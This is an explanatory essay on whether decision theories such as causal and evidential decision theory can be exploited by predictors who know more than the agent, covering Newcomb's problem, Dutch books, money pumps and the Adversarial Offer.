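# Whether decision theories can be exploited by predictors with superior information

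## Decision theories, predictors and what counts as exploitation

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will result. Most versions start from expected utility. For each act, the agent lists the possible outcomes, assigns a number to how good each would be, multiplies each number by a probability and adds up the results. The agent should then take the act with the highest total. Since 1969 philosophers have argued about which probability belongs in that sum. The candidates usually lead to the same choice, but they lead to different ones when someone has forecast the agent's choice and set the payoffs according to the forecast. Critics of various theories have designed offers of this kind on which a theory's followers lose money to the forecaster.

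It is debatable whether a loss to a predictor reveals a fault in the decision theory or only shows that the predictor knew more. Someone who loses at cards to an opponent who can see their hand may have played perfectly well. Losses like those to a predictor might also arise in ordinary circumstances, without anyone trying to make money from the agent.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard example in 1960, and Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B. A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already predicted what the agent will do and gone. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left B empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this, and may take B alone ("one-boxing")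 or both boxes ("two-boxing").

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The being is a predictor in a broad sense, which includes anyone or anything whose forecast of the agent's choice helped determine what the options are worth.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good a world the agent can expect, given that it does the act. For an act A and the possible states of the world K, the sum is

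EDT value of A = Σ P(K | A) × U(A and K)

where P(K | A) is the probability of the state given the act and U is the utility of the result. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* runs the numbers for an agent who is 95% confident that the prediction matches its choice, and who cares about nothing except money:

- One-boxing: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000
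- Two-boxing: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

So the EDT agent takes one box, which has a much higher expected payoff. With these amounts, the two options have equal expected payoffs when the predictor is 50.05% accurate, and EDT favours one-boxing at any higher accuracy.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would bring about, holding fixed the agent's beliefs about everything the act cannot influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives several formulations; the simplest, due to the philosopher David Lewis, is

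CDT value of A = Σ P(K) × U(A and K)

The only visible change is that P(K) has lost its condition. The states must now be ones that the act has no influence over, and the agent weighs them by the probability it already gives them. That restriction matters. A student who reasons "either I will pass or I won't, and in both cases studying is wasted effort" has treated passing as though studying did nothing to bring it about. In Newcomb's problem the corresponding assumption is true, because the money is in the box or it isn't. Call the agent's probability that B is full p:

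- One-boxing: p × 1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p, so the CDT agent doesn't need to settle on a value. Schwarz's chapter adds a friend who has seen inside box B and wants the agent to do well. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether B is full or empty, so the agent can follow this advice without hearing it.

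Under some newer theories, an agent chooses the best policy (a general rule for what to do in each situation) and then follows it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose one in which the agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would turn out best. A good predictor has in effect already worked through that function, so when the agent supposes that it one-boxes, it also supposes that the box is full, and it takes one box. EDT also recommends one-boxing, but for a different reason, and the two theories disagree on other problems.

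### Dutch books and money pumps

Arguments that appeal to lost money are older than Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

Each price is reasonable on its own, but a fair price of 60 cents for a $1 ticket implies a probability of 0.6, and the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1. Prices that are too low can also be exploited. If the agent thought 40 cents was fair for each ticket and would sell at that price, the bookmaker could buy both for 80 cents and collect $1. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, apparently independently, used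 the idea to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. A Dutch book is diachronic if the bookmaker offers the bets at different times, in which case it matters whether the agent foresees the later bets.

A money pump works on preferences in much the same way. It is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with what it started with but less money. For example, an agent might prefer coffee to cocoa, tea to coffee and cocoa to tea, and be willing to pay 10 cents to swap any drink for one it likes better. If it starts with tea, it will pay 10 cents to swap for cocoa, another 10 to swap for coffee, and another 10 to swap back to tea. It then has its tea back and 30 cents less, and since its preferences have not changed, the trader can begin again.

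The bookmaker in the first story doesn't know whether it will rain, and the trader in the second knows only which drinks the agent prefers. The loss comes entirely from the agent's own prices and preferences, which is why these examples persuade people that something is wrong with the agent. A predictor has an information advantage, meaning that it knows something the agent doesn't, either about the world or about what the agent will choose. On the usual understanding, the bookmaker in a genuine Dutch book can't know more than the bettor, so it takes further argument to show that a predictor's winnings reveal a fault in the agent.

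### Earning less, losing on average, losing for certain

People who say that a decision theory "loses money" can mean any of three things, which prove different amounts.

People who call a decision theory exploitable may mean that its followers earn less than the followers of some rival. This alone is a weak objection because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, one can always describe a situation that pays agents simply for using a rival theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The rule is terrible, but its followers will get rich if a reliable predictor pays them for following it and fines everyone else.

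A stronger charge is that a theory's followers lose on average, relative to what they had before accepting the offer. Someone who pays $1 for a ticket with an even chance of paying $1.50 loses 25 cents in expectation, though they gain 50 cents if the ticket wins. This charge is harder to establish when predictors are involved, because calculating an average requires probabilities, and EDT and CDT disagree about whether to use P(K | A) or P(K). A CDT agent can therefore calculate an expected profit on a purchase that everyone around it expects to lose money.

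The buyer of the two rain tickets, by contrast, is certain to lose 20 cents, whatever probabilities are assigned. For this reason, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Dutch books arguably more convincing than expected losses. A sure loss of 20 cents is better evidence against a theory than an average loss of a thousand dollars that the theory's defenders can deny by using different probabilities.

An agent is exploited if it voluntarily loses money to another party, in expectation or for certain, when it could have walked away without a loss. Earning less than someone else does not count as exploitation.

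By that definition, nobody exploits the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem. The two-boxer pays nothing to play and leaves with at least $1,000, which is more than it would have by declining, while a one-boxer can leave with nothing. The predictor does not profit either. If it is 95% accurate, it pays a two-boxer $51,000 on average and a one-boxer $950,000, so a predictor that wanted to save money would prefer two-boxers. The only complaint against two-boxing is that one-boxers do better on average.

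### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers' complaint against two-boxers is known as "Why ain'cha rich?", after Lewis's 1981 paper of that title, in which one-boxers ask why two-boxers are not rich if they are so smart. Lewis, a two-boxer himself, answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. The box was already empty when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". James Joyce, another causal decision theorist, gave a version of the same answer in 1999, arguing that the two kinds of agent were given different options and that the CDT agent made the best of the ones it had.

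Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, traces this reply to Allan Gibbard and William Harper and illustrates it by replacing the predictor with an observer who looks at the agent's eyes and puts the million in box B if they are blue. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green-eyed Green takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is far richer, but gains nothing by leaving $1,000 behind each month. Nobody would conclude from Blue's greater wealth that Green should have left box A behind. On Wells's account, Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with a feature of the agent's brain in place of blue eyes. People with the feature tend to one-box, and they are also the people who find the million in box B.

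Gallow (2019) gives a numerical version of the reply in *Riches and Rationality*, in a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The two-boxer accepts that long-run earnings are relevant to rationality, but wants to compare the acts over the same run of boxes. At Schwarz's 95% accuracy, a two-boxer can expect B to be full one time in twenty, so over that run two-boxing averages $51,000 and one-boxing would have averaged $50,000. Over the run a one-boxer can expect, one-boxing averages $950,000 and two-boxing would have averaged $951,000. The one-boxer compares $950,000 with $51,000, which come from different runs. The two-boxer objects that this comparison credits one-boxing with the contents of the boxes.

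One-boxers can resist the comparison with eye colour, partly for a reason given in Wells's own notes. Blue knows the colour of her eyes before she chooses, so her choice gives her no new evidence about box B, and EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent's choice is strong evidence about what the predictor predicted. On the question of fairness, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that their predictor responds only to the act it expects, whatever the agent's reasons or decision theory. Anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box, so on their view the predictor punishes two-boxers rather than rational agents.

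Whether that is a good answer depends on what makes an option available. The million was never available to most two-boxers if an agent's options are only what it can bring about now, with the boxes as they stand, but it was available if they include whatever would have come with a different decision. *Newcomb University*, a philosophical dialogue about a similar case, notes that opponents of CDT may use a rival notion of availability to block the causalist reply. But choosing between the two notions is very close to choosing between the theories.

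Lewis saw this and, with some regret, called the dispute a standoff. He had hoped both sides could at least agree that a good enough predictor can reward irrational choices, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagined the predictor announcing that it would now leave a million dollars only for agents about to make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. The announcement contradicts itself, because once an agent believes that a choice goes with a million dollars, EDT counts that choice as rational. An EDT agent can be unlucky or surprised, but it cannot knowingly pass up the choice that goes with the riches, as a CDT agent does in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers count this against CDT, while two-boxers attribute it to an odd situation, and both positions are consistent.

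Causal decision theorists can also concede that a disposition to one-box is worth having while still holding that two-boxing is the rational act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise on which an agent with advance warning should cultivate this disposition, since it will prompt a favourable prediction. An agent that faces the choice without having done so has prepared badly, but two-boxing is still its best option. This explains fairly well why two-boxers end up with less money, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks two-boxing is itself the wrong choice. Philosophers remain split. In a 2020 survey, 39% chose two boxes and 31% chose one.

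### The search for voluntary losses

Two-boxers defend their choice in Newcomb's problem by saying that the money was never on offer. After decades of this defence, critics of causal decision theory (CDT) had good reason to want a different sort of case. Suppose an agent pays for something when it could have kept its money. The agent cannot blame the situation it was in if it could have kept the money whatever the predictor had forecast.

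Oesterheld and Conitzer add a practical reason, which is that other people may have a financial motive to exploit CDT agents. A follower of CDT might dismiss Newcomb's problem because nobody will ever face it, so being wrong about it doesn't matter. That defense is much weaker if CDT agents will knowingly buy things at a loss, because anyone able to predict them then has a financial motive to sell to them, whereas no one has such a motive to fill boxes with a million dollars. The rarity of Newcomb's problem is also debated. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that people could plausibly face a choice with its features, against José Luis Bermúdez's view that none of the real-life candidates proposed so far is a true instance.

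Charging admission is not enough to turn Newcomb's problem into that shop. Before the game, a CDT agent can work out that it will two-box and that B will therefore be empty, so, as Oesterheld and Conitzer observe, it will not pay more than $1,000 to play. If the predictor is right only 95% of the time, the limit is $51,000. To take the agent's money, a seller has to make the offer after the prediction, when the agent treats the contents of the boxes as independent of what it does, and has to put the money in a box she expects the agent not to choose.

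## When a bookmaker knows more than the bettor

A bookmaker with better information can take money from a bettor who has made no mistake. A seller who fills boxes according to a forecast of the buyer's choice has the same kind of advantage, because the buyer doesn't know the forecast.

Suppose a fair coin has landed under a cloth. A bettor thinks heads and tails are equally likely, and so regards 50 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin shows tails. The bookmaker, who has already seen that it landed heads, sells the bettor the ticket and keeps the 50 cents. The bettor's probabilities add up to 1 and fit the bettor's evidence. The bookmaker could have profited at any price above zero that the bettor thought fair, so only a bettor who was already certain of heads would have been safe. The loss is therefore not evidence about how well the bettor reasons.

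Hájek writes in *Dutch Book Arguments* that authors usually assume a bookmaker who knows the bettor's prices but no more than the bettor about contingent matters (those that could have turned out differently). The bookmaker with the rain tickets fits this description. Hájek does not think the assumption is strictly necessary. A bookmaker who knows the results "can fleece you in the actual circumstances", but cannot make you lose under every possible result. The tails ticket would have paid out if the coin had landed tails, so selling it was not a Dutch book.

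That answer works for a single ticket, but a bookmaker might always look at the coin first and then sell whichever ticket has lost. A bettor who would pay 50 cents for either ticket then loses however the coin lands, although no fixed set of bets guarantees the loss. Predictors who sell boxes do much the same, since they fill the boxes according to their forecast. To exclude such schemes, one has to require either that the same bets lose in every case or that the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor.

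### Is equal information the right test?

Susan Vineberg's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Dutch Book Arguments*, explains why a Dutch book must not depend on the bookmaker knowing more than the bettor. In a genuine Dutch book, one can deduce from the agent's own beliefs and values that the bets are unfair, so the defect is internal to the agent. A loss that requires the bookmaker to have superior factual knowledge does not reveal such a defect. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, follows Vineberg and includes in the definition that the bookmaker must have no evidence that the bettor lacks.

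Christopher Hitchcock used the same idea to explain away a Dutch book against forgetful people. In W. J. Talbott's example, a woman is 99% sure that she ate spaghetti last night. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, and in a year she will have forgotten this dinner and will put the probability at 10%. A bookmaker could sell her a ticket that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti last night for 99 cents and buy it back in a year for 10 cents, so she would lose 89 cents whatever she ate. Yet nobody thinks it irrational to forget a dinner. Hitchcock's explanation is that she has presumably forgotten the first bet too, since otherwise she could work out how confident she used to be. The bookmaker remembers the bet and so has information that she lacks. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out this explanation in detail.

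David Christensen gives a counterexample to this. A man has just taken a drug whose only effect will be to convince him, an hour from now, that he can fly. At present he would sell for one cent a ticket that pays $1 if he can fly, and in an hour he will buy it back for 99 cents. He knows everything the bookmaker knows, and his present doubts about flying are sensible. A Dutch book can therefore exploit someone who is reasoning well, even when both parties have the same information.

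Equal information might still be necessary for a Dutch book to show anything. Vineberg's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this as plausible but does not fully endorse it. The difficulty is that people differ in logical knowledge. Someone who has not recognised a complicated logical truth might sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that is bound to pay $1. Only a bookmaker who knows more logic could arrange the sale, and the seller may be quite reasonable. But if the point of a Dutch book is to expose inconsistent beliefs, the bookmaker's knowledge is irrelevant, because the consistency of beliefs doesn't depend on what anybody knows.

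### An insider's offer is evidence

The bettor at the cloth could have avoided the loss by considering what the bookmaker might know. Suppose the bettor assigns probability s to the bookmaker having looked and selling only losing tickets, and otherwise assumes that she picks a ticket at random. When she offers a tails ticket, the probability of tails falls from one half to (1 − s)/2. At a 20% suspicion the ticket is worth 40 cents, and at 100% it is worth nothing. EDT and CDT agree about this, because the bettor observes the offer before choosing.

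The economists Milgrom and Stokey prove a general result along these lines in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). They consider risk-averse traders who have already made every exchange that would benefit them all, given their initial beliefs. If each trader then learns something in private, and the traders have rational expectations, they will not agree to any further trade.

Suppose one of them, Ann, offers Bob some shares for $10, and Bob's private information suggests they are worth $11. Bob knows that Ann isn't selling to raise cash, since they would have dealt with that need earlier. She must have learned something that makes $10 a good price for her, so Bob has to lower his estimate. If he still wants to buy, Ann should wonder what he has heard. For the sale to go ahead, both would have to expect a profit from it and know that the other did too. *Learning and Belief Based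 Trade* gives a short proof that this can't happen between traders who start with the same beliefs. Any trade in equilibrium would leave each of them at least as well off, which contradicts the assumption that they had no improvements left to make.

The assumptions are strong, and people evidently do trade on private information. Milgrom and Stokey were aware of this problem, and Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) quotes their closing question of why traders bother to gather information if they cannot profit from it. Even so, the result supports the sound advice that anyone who receives an offer from a better-informed party should ask why that party is making it.

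A CDT agent can follow this advice and still buy a box from a predictor. The seller offers every box regardless of her prediction, so the buyer learns nothing from the offer about where the money is. The buyer's own choice is evidence of where the money is, because the seller tends to leave empty the box she expects the buyer to take, but CDT ignores this evidence when ranking the boxes. Milgrom and Stokey rule out this kind of sale, in which the seller expects to profit from whichever box the buyer takes, the buyer expects to profit from at least one of the boxes, and each knows what the other expects.

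### Knowledge about the world and knowledge about the agent

The bookmaker who looked under the cloth knew a fact about the world that the bettor didn't. A predictor's only advantage over the agent may be knowing what the agent is about to choose and whatever follows from it, such as which box is empty. A defender of CDT might say that losing to someone who knows your next move is just as excusable as losing to someone who has seen the coin.

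Christensen's later work supports that view. Some philosophers have offered a Dutch book against people who are mistaken about their own degrees of belief. Suppose a woman is 60% confident of rain but thinks there is only a 50% chance that her confidence is above 50%. A bookmaker who knows her better can buy a ticket from her for 50 cents that pays $1 if her confidence is above 50%, and collect the dollar. According to Miller, Christensen denies that this is a true Dutch book, because the bookmaker has contingent knowledge that the woman lacks. It makes no difference that the knowledge is about her own beliefs.

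Michael Rescorla raises a related objection in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) to the Dutch book argument for Reflection, the principle that one should now defer to the beliefs one expects to hold later. The forgetful diner and the man who took the drug both violate this principle. Rescorla argues that the Dutch book guarantees a loss only if the bookmaker has infallible access to the agent's degrees of belief, and that there is no good reason to consider only such cases.

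Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, instead distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherence from those that reveal only "self-doubt", a less blameworthy failing. On Briggs's test, as Vineberg's entry explains it, bets that expose incoherence lose in every possible world, including worlds where the agent has different beliefs, while bets that expose self-doubt can pay off in some of those worlds. A predictor's boxes resemble the bets that expose self-doubt, since the same boxes would have made money for a buyer who chose differently. But Briggs was writing about beliefs rather than decision theories, and the test is disputed. Anna Mahtani argues that it counts some cases of mere self-doubt as incoherence, and Joel Pust objects to Mahtani's alternative test.

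Losing money to a predictor may not be excusable, even if the predictor's profit is not strictly a Dutch book. The bookmaker's superior information is a good excuse for a bettor who doesn't suspect it, but a poor one for a bettor who buys a ticket knowing that the bookmaker has already seen the result and sells only losing tickets. A CDT agent who buys a box from a predictor is similarly well informed. It knows the rules and how accurate the forecasts are, and it can predict that whichever box it takes will probably be empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that as soon as the agent has paid, its estimate of the box's value falls to the seller's, though it has learned only which box it chose.

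A defender of CDT therefore can't excuse the purchase by saying the agent lacked information, and has to argue that buying was the right response to what the agent knew. This position is possible because, before choosing, the agent has no idea which box will be empty, and its current probabilities make at least one box worth more than its price. The original dispute between CDT and EDT is about whether those are the right probabilities to use.

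### Removing the bookmaker's advantage

Critics of CDT have also tried to answer the objection directly by constructing cases in which the party that profits knows no more than the agent.

Oesterheld and Conitzer remove the seller's information advantage by using an outside predictor. In their main example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, having put $3 in each box that she expects the buyer not to take. In the modified version, someone else makes the prediction, fills the boxes by the same rule and gives them to the seller, who never looks inside. The seller and the buyer then have the same information about the contents, but the CDT agent still buys and the seller still expects to make money.

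This device doesn't remove the predictor's advantage, but it does show that a buyer and a seller with the same information can disagree about the value of a purchase. The seller considers what a box is worth given that the buyer takes it, while the CDT buyer does not. The bookmaker in the coin example could also have given the losing ticket to a clerk who knew nothing about the coin, and the bettor would have been no better off. But a bettor who knew about that arrangement would refuse the clerk's ticket, whether the bettor followed CDT or EDT. With the boxes, the CDT agent knows about the arrangement and buys anyway.

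Abram Demski replies differently to the charge of cheating. His bookmaker sells a CDT agent a side bet before a decision and buys it back for less as part of the decision itself. Someone might object that the bookmaker is taking advantage of the agent's not yet knowing what it will do. Demski accepts that insider information would spoil the argument, because a bookmaker who knew every logical fact could unfairly take money from any agent who didn't.

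Demski argues that his own bookmaker needs no forecast, because the scheme makes the same profit whichever act the agent chooses. To set it up, the bookmaker needs only the values that EDT and CDT assign to some act and the probability that the agent will do it, all of which the agent already knows. The agent also observes nothing new between the two trades. Even if it did, he adds, new information could justify selling a bet back sometimes but not always, since an agent who knows that it will always want to sell should not have bought.

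This is a better answer than the outside predictor, because it doesn't rely on anyone's forecast to choose the bets. It works only if the agent gives the act some probability above zero. If the agent is certain that it won't do the act, a bet that pays only if it does is worthless to the agent, and the bookmaker can't sell it. EDT and CDT must also assign different values to the act, and in Newcomb's problem they do so because of the predictor. The bookmaker needs no special knowledge of the agent, but something else in the situation has to be linked to the agent's choice in a way that the agent's knowledge doesn't account for.

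### When the agent knows what the predictor knows

One fact screens off a second from a third if someone who knows the first learns nothing more about the third by learning the second. For example, Blue already knows her eye colour, so she learns nothing more about the money from her choice of box. Similarly, under EDT, an act is evidence about a prediction only if the predictor knew something about the act that the agent doesn't.

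Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem relies entirely on a brain scan. Half of all scans give a 90% chance that the person will one-box and half give a 10% chance, and these figures are accurate. The predictor then uses a randomising device to fill box B with the probability the scan gave. Among people who one-box, 90% had the higher reading, so an agent who hasn't seen its scan calculates that B is full with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 if it one-boxes. By the same reasoning, the probability is 0.18 if it two-boxes.

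| What the agent knows | Chance B is full, if it one-boxes | Chance B is full, if it two-boxes | EDT value of one-boxing | EDT value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has not read the scan | 82% | 18% | $820,000 | $181,000 |
| The scan gave 90% | 90% | 90% | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| The scan gave 10% | 10% | 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 |

CDT recommends two-boxing in every row. EDT recommends one-boxing to an agent who hasn't read the scan, and two-boxing to one who has, whatever the scan showed. An agent who has read it still doesn't know whether B is full, but it has all the evidence the predictor had, so its own choice gives it no further evidence about B. Demski concludes that EDT recommends two-boxing far more often than people think, including against a moderately good predictor who knows no more about the choice than the agent does.

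Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, turns this into a theorem. Hoang divides the agent into one system that forms beliefs and another that makes decisions, so that the agent can be uncertain about its own choice. The predictor starts from the same prior probabilities as the agent and has all of the agent's data, and perhaps more. It calculates a probability that the agent will one-box, and fills the opaque box with that probability, as in the scan example. Let R be the large prize and r the small one. Let p be the agent's own probability that it will one-box, and σ² the variance of the predictor's figure, as the agent estimates it. Then, by EDT's way of ranking acts, one-boxing is at least as good as two-boxing exactly when

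r / R ≤ σ² / (p(1 − p))

The right-hand side is the fraction of the agent's uncertainty about its own choice that the agent expects the predictor's extra data to remove. It also equals the amount by which the choice changes the probability that the box is full. In the scan example, p is 0.5 and σ² is 0.16, so the ratio is 0.64, which is the difference between 82% and 18%. If the predictor has no extra data, the ratio is 0 and the agent should two-box. The ratio approaches 1 as the predictor comes close to knowing everything about the choice.

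With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the left-hand side is only 0.001. An agent who thinks it is equally likely to take either action would need to believe only that the predictor's figure is typically about 1.6 percentage points away from 50%. This threshold is equivalent to the 50.05% accuracy at which EDT switches to one-boxing in the standard problem. The predictor must have some advantage, though it can be tiny.

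Hoang thinks such advantages are realistic. A brain scanner might detect a decision a fraction of a second before the person is aware of it, and a philosopher who has put Newcomb's problem to generations of students might predict a new student's answer better than the student can. The theorem doesn't cover cases where each side has data the other lacks. Hoang calls these cases the most realistic and leaves them open.

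A predictor can also cause difficulties without knowing more than the agent. In another of Hoang's results, an agent must choose one of n closed boxes. A predictor with exactly the same data works out how likely the agent thinks it is to take each box, and puts a prize in the first box whose probability is 1/n or less. The agent can do the same calculation, so it knows where the prize is. But with ten boxes, it must also believe there is at least a 90% chance that it will take a different one. If it had been confident of acting on what it knows, it would have given that box a high probability, and the prize would be in another box. The agent misses a prize but pays nothing, so nobody has exploited it.

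Reading the scan would also protect a CDT agent from a seller of boxes. The agent would know which box the seller expected it to take, buy the other one and make a profit. The seller can make money only if the forecast contains information about the buyer's choice that the buyer can't work out before paying.

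## One offer that costs a causal decision theorist money on average

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller shows a buyer two closed boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she did not expect him to buy, so if she expected him to buy nothing, both boxes contain $3. The buyer knows these rules and knows that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

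He cares only about money and is neutral about risk, which means that an even chance of $2 is worth exactly $1 to him. He has no coin or other random device that the seller can't predict. His profit depends on his choice and her forecast:

| | Seller expected B1 | Seller expected B2 | Seller expected no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

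### What the seller earns and what the buyer computes

Whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 75% chance that the seller saw it coming and left it empty. If she made any kind of mistake, the box contains $3. Her expected gain on a sale is therefore

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

With a hundred such customers she would collect $100 and expect to hand back $75.

The CDT buyer starts from his probabilities about what is already in the boxes. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy B1, B2 and nothing. These add up to 1. B1 contains money if she expected B2 or nothing, and B2 contains money if she expected B1 or nothing, so he calculates:

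- Chance that B1 contains $3: p₂ + p₀
- Chance that B2 contains $3: p₁ + p₀

These two probabilities add up to p₁ + p₂ + 2p₀, or 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so they can't both be less than one half. He must therefore give at least one box a 50% chance or better of containing $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, at least 50 cents more than its price. Declining is worth nothing, so under CDT he should buy.

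Suppose he thinks there is a 70% chance that she expected him to buy B1, a 20% chance that she expected him to buy B2 and a 10% chance that she expected no sale. He then thinks B1 has a 30% chance of containing money and B2 has an 80% chance. He expects to lose 10 cents on average if he buys B1 and to gain $1.40 if he buys B2, so he buys B2. If he is instead confident that he will decline, and thinks the seller has almost certainly foreseen this, he also thinks both boxes are almost certainly full. He then expects to gain even more by buying, nearly $2 from either box.

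EDT uses the probability that a box contains money given that the buyer takes it, which is 25% for either box. Each purchase therefore has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1, or minus 25 cents, so EDT recommends declining. Oesterheld and Conitzer think the other theories that recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem would also recommend declining.

### How accurate the seller has to be

A seller can make money with much less than 75% accuracy if she changes the prize. She knows a CDT buyer will take one of the two boxes, so she can be right half the time by guessing. Suppose she is right with probability ½ + e, where e is her edge over guessing, and let M be the prize.

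The buyer will always find at least one box with a 50% chance or better of holding M, so he is sure to want a box if M/2 is more than $1. The prize must therefore be above $2. The seller pays out only when she is wrong, which happens with probability ½ − e, so she profits if (½ − e) × M is less than $1. Rearranged, the two conditions are

$2 < M < $2 / (1 − 2e)

There is room between these limits whenever e is above zero.

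For a 55% predictor, e is 0.05 and the upper limit is about $2.22. With the original $3 prize, the seller would lose an average of 35 cents per sale. With a $2.10 prize, she pays out an average of 0.45 × $2.10, or 94.5 cents, and keeps 5.5 cents, while the buyer expects to make at least 5 cents. Luck could easily hide the seller's average profit for a thousand sales.

| Seller's accuracy | Prizes that tempt the buyer and leave her a profit | Her average profit with a $2.10 prize |
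|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | −$0.05 |
| 55% | $2 to $2.22 | $0.055 |
| 75% | $2 to $4 | $0.475 |
| 90% | $2 to $10 | $0.79 |
| 100% | Anything above $2 | $1.00 |

In the last row, the buyer loses his dollar for certain, and Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a perfect predictor would make the offer a Dutch book.

### Death in Damascus

Adversarial Offer derives from a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper used in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

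To make this a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper suppose that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ago from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if he is in the city listed in the book and survives if he is in the other one. Under CDT, staying in Damascus is better the more likely he thinks it is that the book lists Aleppo. But inclining towards staying gives him evidence that the book lists Damascus, so Aleppo begins to look better. Inclining towards Aleppo has the opposite effect. Philosophers call this decision instability, and a buyer choosing between B1 and B2 faces it too.

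In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the story, Death's predictions are perfect, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. The agent will die wherever it goes, so it would do better to stay and save the $1,000, but a CDT agent may well flee. They also imagine offering the agent, for $1, a truly random coin that would give it a 50% chance of escaping. The CDT agent refuses because it calculates that one of the cities already gives it at least a 50% chance of survival, even though it believes it is doomed without the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares say that someone could turn this mistake into a money pump, but they don't construct one.

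The story is a poor example of exploitation because Death isn't trying to sell the man anything, and the man can't avoid the appointment by declining an offer. An EDT agent dies too. At most, the version with the $1,000 journey shows a CDT agent wasting money in a hopeless situation.

### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, add a safe option. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between the boxes. If he expected the agent to take one box, he put all $100 in the other. If he expected the agent to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

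CDT never recommends the envelope. Whatever the agent believes about how the money is divided, its expected values for the two boxes add up to $100, so they can't both be below $40. But if the Frustrater is right 75% of the time, an agent who takes a box averages at most $25. Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* points out that CDT agents almost always get nothing when the Frustrater is nearly perfect.

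Two-boxers can't give the reply they give in Newcomb's problem, that the richer agents had more money on offer, because every agent here finds $100 in the boxes and $40 in the envelope. Spencer and Wells observe that a close variant of The Frustrater also lacks that inequality. They are two-boxers themselves, and they conclude that two-boxing needs a better defence than CDT's rule. But two-boxing and taking the envelope are awkward to defend together, as Borchert and Spencer emphasise in *Newcomb, Frustrated* with a hybrid of Newcomb's problem and The Frustrater.

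The agent in The Frustrater isn't exploited, because it can't leave with less than it brought. At worst, it misses $40 that it could have had. A small change to the case makes exploitation possible. Suppose the $40 already belongs to the agent and someone offers to sell it either box for $40. Every payoff falls by $40, so CDT ranks the options as before and recommends buying a box. A seller who predicts correctly 75% of the time then makes at least $15 on average. Adversarial Offer is a similar case, with smaller sums and a slightly different rule for filling the boxes. Spencer changes the case differently in Two Rooms, where the agent can accept less money to avoid The Frustrater altogether.

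### A buyer who dislikes risk

Perhaps the envelope seems so sensible because, unlike the boxes, it is safe. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, uses this to defend CDT. He borrows a theory from Lara Buchak in which an agent evaluates an option by starting with the value of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement multiplied by a weight. A cautious agent might square the probability of an improvement to get its weight, so a 50% chance counts for only 25%.

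Suppose such an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the Frustrater expected the envelope and a 25% chance that he expected each box. Each box then has a 75% chance of containing at least $50 and a 25% chance of containing $100. The cautious value of a box is 0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50, or $31.25, so the agent takes the envelope. Solomon doesn't say whether this kind of caution is rational. Causal decision theorists can incorporate it into CDT if it is, and can otherwise dismiss the envelope's appeal as a familiar mistake.

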